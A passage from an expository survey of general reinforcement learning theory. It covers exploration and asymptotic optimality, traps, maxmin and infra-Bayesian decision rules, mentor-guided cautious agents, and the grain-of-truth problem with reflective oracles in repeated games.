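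**Optimism**, Sunehag and Hutter's approach from the second section, also leads an agent to explore. The agent acts on its most favourable hypothesis, so it either receives the reward that hypothesis predicts or gains evidence against it. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism gives weak optimality in a restricted set of environments.

None of these methods achieves strong optimality for all computable environments, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can, at least when the discount scheme is computable. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run lowers its value by a fixed amount. Another computable environment is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of "down" raises the reward to 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run,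 so its value stays at 0.5 or less when it could be at least 0.75.

An agent that randomises can escape this argument. Its probability of exploring can fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often, as happens when that probability is 1/t at time t. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this to construct **Inq** (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). In each cycle, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are the most informative plans of that length. It takes the next step of an expedition with probability proportional to the expected information gain, but at most 1/(m²(m + 1)).

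The proof that Inq is strongly optimal again uses the fact that Inq can learn only a finite amount, so its exploration probabilities must go to zero. Once Inq would learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, its predictions are nearly right for every plan, so the best policy under its mixture is nearly the best in the true environment. The proof assumes that the agent does not become ever more patient, and it gives no bound on how long this takes. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue an expedition, so the chance of completing a ten-step expedition through these decisions alone is at most about 10^−30 per attempt.

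Kim and Lee reach a similar guarantee with their agent **AIQI**, which predicts its total reward over the next H cycles instead of predicting percepts. Its predictors are mixtures, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Each total becomes known only after H cycles, so the agent runs several predictors in rotation. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Every action therefore remains part of the agent's own policy, for which Bayesian learning makes accurate predictions.

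Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen ε if the designer sets its parameters suitably. The proof requires the mixtures to contain the true distribution of the agent's future rewards. This condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a hypothetical oracle designed for such circular cases. AIXI is self-optimising for any class that has a self-optimising policy, but AIQI may not be.

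| Agent | What makes it explore | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Expected reward | None in general |
| Thompson sampling | New draws from the posterior | In mean |
| BayesExp | Information gain above a falling threshold | Weak, if the horizon grows slowly |
| Optimism | The most favourable hypothesis | Weak, in restricted classes |
| Inq | Chance, in proportion to information gain | Strong, with a bounded horizon |
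| AIQI | A fixed chance of a random action | Strong up to ε, if its mixtures contain the truth |

These guarantees have limits that better design cannot remove. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no program can compute a deterministic policy that is even weakly optimal for all computable environments, because an environment can run the same program and reward only the action it does not choose. They also show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal when the reward in cycle k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights are almost the same as 1/k², which satisfies Hutter's condition for self-optimising behaviour in ergodic Markov decision processes. The growing patience that such weights produce helps an agent that can undo its mistakes, but in the class of all computable environments it requires ever longer experiments.

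### Tests in small mazes

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared approximations of several of these agents in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The penalty was 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Apart from its reward, an agent perceived only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Each agent planned 6 cycles ahead using 600 simulated futures, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the scores were averages over 50 runs.

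The mixture agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled at a poor one and never found the best. Thompson sampling did worse than the mixture agent in the standard test, despite its guarantee. Each draw typically sent the agent to wait on a single tile, and the agent could not plan a route to an imagined dispenser more than 6 steps away. The gap narrowed when every agent had 100 milliseconds per decision and looked 10 cycles ahead, because planning for one candidate takes less computation than planning for the whole mixture.

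Aslanides and colleagues also tested agents that seek only knowledge. In one run, an agent that maximised information gain found the dispenser within about 36 cycles, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by cycle 440. Agents that sought improbable percepts could get stuck at a source of random noise, including the dispenser.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the comparison. It performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in small mazes, but in 20-by-20-tile mazes both Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling. These experiments mostly measure how well an agent performs with a short planning horizon, which theorems about the infinite future don't predict.

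The early mazes had no traps. For their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues placed a trap in each tile with probability 0.2, and a trapped agent received a reward of −30 in every later cycle. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into a trap. An agent that let a mentor explore for it did better than all three, because the mentor knew where the traps were.

### An optimal explorer must try everything

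The mazes illustrate a theorem from the same 2020 paper. If a recognisable situation occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, carry out every plan that a program can compute from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a strongly optimal agent carries out a one-step plan only n times. Consider an environment that copies the true one until the agent has carried out the plan n + 1 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent never sees anything that distinguishes it from the true one. Each time the agent has another chance to carry out the plan, doing so would secure a value of 1, but its actual value stays lower by a fixed amount. Because this gap does not go to zero, the agent is not strongly optimal, which contradicts the assumption. Cohen and colleagues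 then extend the argument to longer plans one step at a time.

The argument assumes that the agent's actual value does not approach the maximum, because an agent that already had the maximum value could safely stop exploring. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even without this assumption.

Suppose that, in some recurring situation, a plan would destroy the agent with a probability of at least 1%, and the agent keeps carrying it out. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. In the long run, the agent is destroyed with probability one unless destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated when this happens. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, limited to situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time. The conclusion follows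 directly for AIQI, because it always has some chance of taking a random action and so will eventually carry out, by chance, any short destructive sequence that remains available.

The imaginary environment in this proof, like the one in the dogmatic prior, matches what the agent has seen so far. But here an untried plan leads to paradise, while in the dogmatic prior a deviation leads to ruin. A Bayesian agent weighs such possibilities by their prior weights, and may reasonably ignore a paradise that has a probability of one in a trillion. Asymptotic optimality requires success in every candidate environment, whatever its weight, so the agent must act on an improbable paradise just as it would on a probable one.

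The theorem is less alarming for any particular period of time, because it doesn't specify when destruction comes, and an asymptotically optimal agent may behave in any way for its first trillion cycles. "Incapacitated" can also be too strong a word for an agent that cannot destroy itself. A chess program in that position has lost nothing, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself.

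### Giving up part of the ideal

One response is to consider only environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. The measure of success is then often regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that traps make it impossible to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling's regret does grow more slowly than time if the agent can always switch to the best policy and recover most of the value, and if the discount scheme meets mild conditions.

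For small, fully observed problems, researchers can now say how much exploration costs. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study Thompson sampling in a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. The agent draws a new model at the start of each episode. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K, its expected regret is at most

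√(S A H³ K)

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the expression equals 200√K. Over a million episodes, that is an average of 0.2 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. Running four times as many episodes halves this average.

Earlier proofs of the best rate covered only modified versions of the method, and the sharpest results for the plain version assumed special priors. Goo and Hong allow any prior, including one in which learning about one state changes beliefs about all the others. Their proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled model and the true model have the same probability distribution. The best achievable values in the two models are therefore equal on average. The expected regret then comes only from the difference between what the agent's policy earns in the sampled model and what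 it earns in the true one, and this difference shrinks with more data.

The theorem holds for "any prior", but the regret is an average over true models drawn from that same prior, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior fits the world badly. The theorem also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake lasts more than H steps. Cohen and colleagues object to relying on such assumptions outside the laboratory. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise is different, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't.

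Another response is to accept that a sensible agent sometimes stops exploring. As a child, one of the 2020 paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. His caution fails the standard of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide in the same way that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The quality of that decision depends on how good its prior is, and a dogmatic prior produces the same caution without good reason.

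Cohen and colleagues suggest that people manage this problem partly through their upbringing. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown dangers to leave alone. An agent that defers to a mentor while it explores gets similar protection, but it is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor eventually.

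## Guarding against bad hypotheses instead of averaging over them

The agents in the previous section average over hypotheses with a single set of weights, so bad weights can lead them into a trap or stop them from exploring. An agent can instead keep a set of priors, evaluate each policy under the prior that is worst for that policy, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility in its worst case. This rule is called maxmin expected utility.

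Suppose that in the example with actions A, B and C, the agent knows only that p, the weight of hypothesis 1, lies between 0.3 and 0.9. With one cycle left, the expected rewards are:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Action B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Action C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The agent takes C, which guarantees 0.7. If the right weight is 0.9, C is worth 0.2 less than A. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter rule for the same set, under which an agent prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under every prior. This rule ranks C above B but cannot rank A against C.

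A cautious agent may still explore when it has more cycles. Starting with A reveals the true hypothesis, so over n cycles it yields n − 1 + p, which is at least n − 0.7. Always taking C yields 0.7n. Over two cycles, C has the better worst case (1.4 versus 1.3), but over three cycles, starting with A does (2.3 versus 2.1). If a wrong action led to a trap, starting with A would guarantee only 0.3n, and the agent would take C however many cycles it had.

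### What the rule gives up

In Ellsberg's example from the second section, suppose the agent considers every mix of red and black balls possible in the second urn. The worst-case chance of winning is zero whether the agent bets on red or on black. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, however, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so randomising between the two bets has a better worst case than either bet alone.

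Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition rules out a preference for mixing equally good bets. It requires that two equally good options stay equally good when the agent mixes each with the same third option. But if an agent finds bets on red and black equally good and prefers a mix of the two, then mixing each with a bet on black improves only the bet on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, therefore require independence only when the third option gives the same result in every state of the world. They add a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that a mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these hold exactly when the agent ranks each option f by

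min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P

for some utility function and some closed, convex set C of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine C uniquely.

Randomising also helps in the two-cycle example. If a fair coin decides between A and B in the first cycle, the expected total is 1.5 under both hypotheses, which beats the 1.4 from C. No policy can guarantee more, and an averaging agent with p = 0.5, the least favourable weight in the set, expects the same total. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result for regret, that a policy's largest regret in any environment equals its largest average regret under any prior. This holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term, and a prior may put all its weight on one environment.

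### Plans that change when the set is updated

If the coin selects A, the agent wants to abandon the plan it has just made, because it now calculates that A guarantees only 1.3 while C guarantees 1.4. An averaging agent that updates by Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, because its later choices carry out the plan that was best at the start.

An example from Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* shows that evidence can cause the same conflict. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments but cannot assign probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

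| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent then looks only at the rewards still available, it becomes indifferent, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

The infra-Bayesian update restores the original preference by recording the value the agent would have received had the coin landed tails. Under the plan, that branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. To these values the agent adds half of what each answer earns after heads. The worst case is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

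A toss that did not happen still matters to the agent because the guarantee of 0.5 applied to the whole plan, and the agent loses it by optimising each branch separately. The drawback is that the agent needs more information for this update than for Bayes' rule. Besides the probabilities of what happened, it needs the rewards and its own plans for what did not happen.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

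Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, applies worst-case choice to learning agents. It is meant for situations where the true environment is not among the candidates. The world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complex, so the agent cannot hold an exact model of it. The agent may still learn some of the world's properties, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0.

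An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments that share a property, and the agent assumes the worst about anything the hypothesis doesn't specify. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are much harder to predict, and they may react to what it did before.

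The agent can still give its hypotheses prior weights. In the simplest case, the value of a policy is then

Σ w(i) × (lowest value of the policy in any environment that hypothesis i allows)

The agent values each policy by its worst case within each hypothesis, then averages those values across hypotheses. If every hypothesis contains a single environment, the formula reduces to the ordinary mixture. A hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case, such as "anything may happen", adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

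An agent that plans for the worst case can still do well in a favourable environment. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Several hypotheses may be true at once, for example "this arm gives a reward at least 40% of the time" and "this arm gives a reward at least 80% of the time". An agent with low regret against all of them gets at least roughly the reward guaranteed by the most favourable true hypothesis. For small problems made up of repeated episodes, they prove that regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

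### Experiments with safe and risky worlds

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Given a single prior, the learner behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

The main test used a machine with two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agents did not know which was which. In a safe world, that was all they had to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and judged each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. It still used ordinary probabilities for which arm was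 the 0.7 arm.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
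| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was correct, but kept pulling the dangerous arm when its prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent. It stuck to the worse arm, which behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so it never learned that the other arm was harmless.

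The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. If w is the weight on a risky world, an agent that knows which arm pays more often values that arm at 0.7 − 10w, which is below 0.3 whenever w is above 0.04. A Bayesian agent with equal weight on the two kinds of world would therefore have been cautious too. The experiment shows how much damage a confident and badly wrong prior can do, but it does not show that averaging itself makes an agent reckless.

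Another test is weaker evidence. One arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second arm, which guaranteed a reward probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single extreme cases, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second. All the tests used small problems in which actions do not change the state of the world.

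### The Golden Handcuffs agent

An agent with a single mixture can also be cautious if the mixture includes environments with large enough losses. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an arrangement they call "Golden Handcuffs", in which the agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its candidate environments include rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose.

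Suppose L is 1,000 and a new plan has a 0.3% chance of leading to −1,000 in every later cycle. Even if the plan otherwise earns the maximum of 1, its value is at most 0.997 − 3, or about −2. A familiar plan worth 0.9 is far better.

The agent also has one or more mentors, which are trusted humans or AI policies that can act in its place. A mentor takes over in two situations:

1. The agent's highest expected value falls to −1 or below. A mentor then chooses the next action.
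2. A random draw calls for exploration, which happens with probability t^(−1/3) in cycle t. A randomly chosen mentor then acts for a stretch of cycles that grows slowly with t.

At all other times, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action for its mixture.

The first theorem bounds how often the agent does worse than the best mentor. For any ε above zero, the number of cycles among the first T in which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε). The comparison covers mentors that the agent selects often enough, and it starts from the history the agent has reached. The theorem assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight and never gives a negative reward.

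The second theorem concerns safety. Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + c)

for a certain constant c, the agent's own optimising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. This requires a universal prior. Such a prior includes an environment that matches the agent's whole experience but gives −L forever once E happens, much like the environment behind the dogmatic prior. Evidence cannot count against this environment until E happens, and its share of belief is at least about 2^(−K(E)). With L this large, that share is enough to bring the value of causing E down to −1 or below.

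One precedent may not be enough to allow the agent to cause E itself. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + c). If that ratio is 1,024, mentors must have caused all of the first 37 occurrences.

A larger L makes the agent safer but weakens its performance guarantee. Ruling out events for which K(E) + c is 20 requires an L of about one million. The bound on the total squared shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which for this L is larger than T until about 2 × 10^38 cycles have passed. Since the squared shortfall can't exceed 1 per cycle, the total can't exceed T, so the bound gives no information before then. The agent may do much better than the bound guarantees.

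### The earlier pessimistic agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent simplifies a design from Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The earlier agent ranks environments by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the environments in that set. In the one-cycle example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with β = 0.5 considers only hypothesis 1 and takes A. With β = 0.95 it considers both hypotheses and takes C.

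This agent has one mentor. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. It defers if the mentor would earn more in that environment than the agent's own worst case, by at least a random margin. It also defers if its worst case is zero for every policy. Its actual rewards always exceed a small positive number, so zero has the same role here as −L has for the newer agent.

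Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also prove that the agent probably respects precedent. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it first is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where μ_E is an environment identical to the true one until E happens and giving zero reward from then on. If its prior weight is one in a billion, β has to be within 10^−11 of 1 to keep this probability below 1%.

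The weight of μ_E depends on the complexity of both the whole environment and E, whereas the L that the newer agent needs depends only on E. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. The newer agent also allows several mentors and has a rate of convergence, which the earlier one lacks. However, a designer can restrict the earlier agent to environments that a program can simulate within set time and memory limits, although planning remains very slow.

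Both agents assume that the true environment is among their candidates. They deal with the danger of traps, while infra-Bayesianism mainly deals with cases where the agent has no exact model of its environment.

### Does caution lead to paralysis?

Extreme caution can be worse than none. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which always maximising an agent's worst-case return did more harm than good. Milder caution also has drawbacks. The Golden Handcuffs agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so if a simple program can recognise an achievement beyond every mentor's ability, the agent may never reach it.

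The mentor-guided agents avoid complete paralysis because their fears fade when nothing bad happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of cycles in which low value triggers a mentor is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1 / w(μ))

however long the agent lives. This works because the agent quickly becomes confident about the near future, even though its confidence about the whole future may grow extremely slowly.

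Random exploration also becomes rare, but only slowly under the published schedule. With a discount factor of 0.99, when the agent is a million cycles old, a stretch of mentor control lasts about 230 cycles, and the next begins about 100 cycles after it ends, on average. Mentors are then in control roughly 70% of the time. At a trillion cycles, they are in control about 4% of the time.

A cautious agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit any pattern it was more than 99% sure of, and they suspect that people often miss such patterns. Nobody has tested this with a capable agent.

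### Who chooses the set?

Small changes to a set of priors can reverse a decision. If p lies between 0.69 and 0.9, the agent in the one-cycle example takes C, but if p lies between 0.71 and 0.9, it takes A. A maxmin agent doesn't need one exact weight, but someone still has to choose the limits of the set. If the set includes every possible prior, the agent judges each action only by how it does in the worst environment for that action.

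Each proposal still requires this choice, but in a different place. Cohen and Hutter derive the set from a posterior, so it depends on the original prior and on β. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on L and on the universal machine behind the prior. Infra-Bayesian agents need a list of hypotheses and usually weights for them. In the experiment with two arms, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided catastrophe because its designers had included risky worlds among its hypotheses. Otherwise, it would have pulled the dangerous arm as readily as the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior.

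The best reply is that listing dangers is easier than assigning them accurate probabilities. A designer may know that an arm could be dangerous without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 99%. With mentor-guided agents, the designer doesn't have to list the dangers at all, because the agents' candidate hypotheses include disasters following every event of a certain kind, including ones nobody thought to describe. But the designer must trust the mentors never to cause a disaster, even when they take over in situations the agent has created.

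## Worlds that contain other Bayesian agents

Most guarantees for mixture agents assume that the true environment is one of the candidates. This assumption is hard to meet when the environment contains another agent of the same kind. To one player in a game, the environment consists of the rules and the other players' policies. If the other players also hold mixtures, their policies depend on what they believe about the first player, whose policy depends on what it believes about them. AIXI's candidates, for example, do not include worlds with a second AIXI agent.

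One response is infra-Bayesianism, which does not require exact models of other agents. Another is to look for a class of candidates large enough to contain the agents that use it.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin every round. The matcher wins 1 if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher cares only about the current round and gives positive weight to every deterministic policy that a program can compute. It then shows whichever side it thinks the mismatcher is more likely to show.

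No program can compute the matcher's policy. If one could, another program could run it to find out which side the matcher was about to show, then show the other side, and the matcher would lose every round. But this opponent is itself a computable deterministic policy, so the matcher gives it positive weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, the matcher can mispredict the opponent at most nine times, by the counting argument in the fourth section, so it cannot lose every round.

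The best response to a mixture over these computable policies is therefore outside the class, so a mismatcher with the same kind of mixture would give the matcher's actual policy zero weight. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing policy does not solve the problem. The mismatcher's mixture and best response then change, and the new best response may be missing from the matcher's class. Adding that policy changes the matcher's best response in turn, and so on. Including all policies also fails, because there are uncountably many and a mixture can give positive weight to only countably many.

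The players need a class that contains the best responses to mixtures over its own members. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of this kind. A player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive weight to what the other players do.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. The theorem covers games that repeat the same round forever, in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. Each player must treat the others' choices of policy as independent and plan optimally given its beliefs. Then, for any ε above zero, play eventually becomes and stays almost exactly what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce.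 The players do not need to know one another's payoffs, or that the others are Bayesian.

The proof starts from merging of opinions, which makes each player's forecasts of the actual course of play nearly correct. Players may still be wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes. In a repeated game these errors do not affect the result, because replacing the untested reactions with the ones the players expect makes the expectations true without changing the course of play.

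*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With typical payoffs, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. The policy gₜ cooperates for t rounds or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy g∞ follows the same rule without the limit on rounds, so it defects only if the other player defects first.

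Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.9 puts nearly all its weight on g∞ and g₁₀. It does best to cooperate for the first nine rounds. If it defects in round 10, it earns 3 at once and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 12. If it keeps cooperating, it gets 20 against g∞ but only 10.1 against g₁₀, which defects in round 11 while the player is still cooperating. Cooperating is better when the weight of g∞ is above about 0.19. Waiting until round 11 to defect is never best, so the best policy is either g∞ or g₉, and both belong to the class.

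Two such players have a grain of truth about each other if each gives every policy in the class positive weight. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the class removes this grain of truth. After defecting once against tit-for-tat, a patient player does best to cooperate through one round of retaliation, which restores cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because the original policies never return to cooperation and tit-for-tat would answer the retaliation with another defection.

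### Two impossibility results

Larger classes seemed out of reach for two decades. John Nachbar proved that, in games such as matching pennies, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

1. The players learn to predict each other.
2. The class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping heads and tails.
3. For every randomised policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always takes an action to which the randomised policy gives more than some fixed probability.
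4. Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict arises much as it does in the argument about computable policies. If the class contains a deterministic version of the matcher's policy, it also contains the same policy with heads and tails swapped. An opponent playing this swapped policy wins at least a fixed share of rounds against the matcher, yet the matcher should learn to predict it and win almost always.

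Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A player that maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only if its options have exactly equal expected value. If matching on heads pays 1.02 instead of 1, the matcher is indifferent only if it believes its opponent will play heads with probability exactly 1/2.02, or about 0.495. If the payoffs vary by small random amounts from a continuous range, exact indifference has probability zero, so the players do not randomise. If they also learned to predict each other, both would know the next moves, and the player about to lose would want to switch.

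### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A program could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's program. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever finishes. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, called a reflective oracle. An oracle, in computer science, is a hypothetical device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle works as follows:

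1. A program submits a question consisting of a program T, an input and a threshold p. It asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, given that T may consult the same oracle.
2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed odds.
4. If T might run forever without output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs and answers accordingly.

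The third rule prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Always returning yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always returning no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows the oracle to randomise. No other odds work. For example, if the oracle returned yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would then have to return no every time.

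If the threshold in the same program is 0.7, the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

A program can find the probability of any output by asking the oracle questions that each halve the remaining range. With ten questions it can get within about a thousandth, without running the program that produces the output. The fourth rule also turns every semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution, in the same way for every program that consults the oracle.

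To choose between two actions with values between 0 and 1, an agent can build a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2

and ask whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. With equal values, the oracle may randomise, which costs the agent nothing.

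Suppose two players use a reflective oracle to choose their moves in a single round of matching pennies, and each knows the other's program. If the oracle made the matcher show heads with probability 0.6, the mismatcher would prefer tails, and the matcher would then prefer tails too. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, including long games with many players, programs with a reflective oracle can play policies that are all best responses to one another.

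### A class that contains its own best responses

The players in that result know each other's policies. To model players who have to learn them, Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all policies that programs can play with access to coin tosses and one fixed reflective oracle. The class includes every computable policy. It is also countable, so a mixture can give every member positive weight.

A suitable mixture ζ is itself a member of the class. This is easy to show if the weights add to exactly one. Weights based on program length add to less than one, so Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that queries the oracle about its own earlier predictions and uses the answers to scale its next ones. The mixture ζ satisfies the dominance inequality from the first section, with policies in place of environments.

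A player that expects each opponent to follow ζ faces an environment whose probabilities it can find with the oracle. It can then use the oracle to break ties between its actions, so at least one of its best responses is in the class. The other players' beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, meaning they give the player's actual policy positive probability. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, such players come to behave almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game with known payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

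This is surprising, because a Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomise. The players randomise because they let the oracle break ties. A player could break every tie by showing heads, but its policy might then fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because the class violates the third condition. In round t, one of its policies queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so this policy differs from each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range and this class is countable. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value by influencing the players' beliefs through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never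 finish.

### Games with unknown rules

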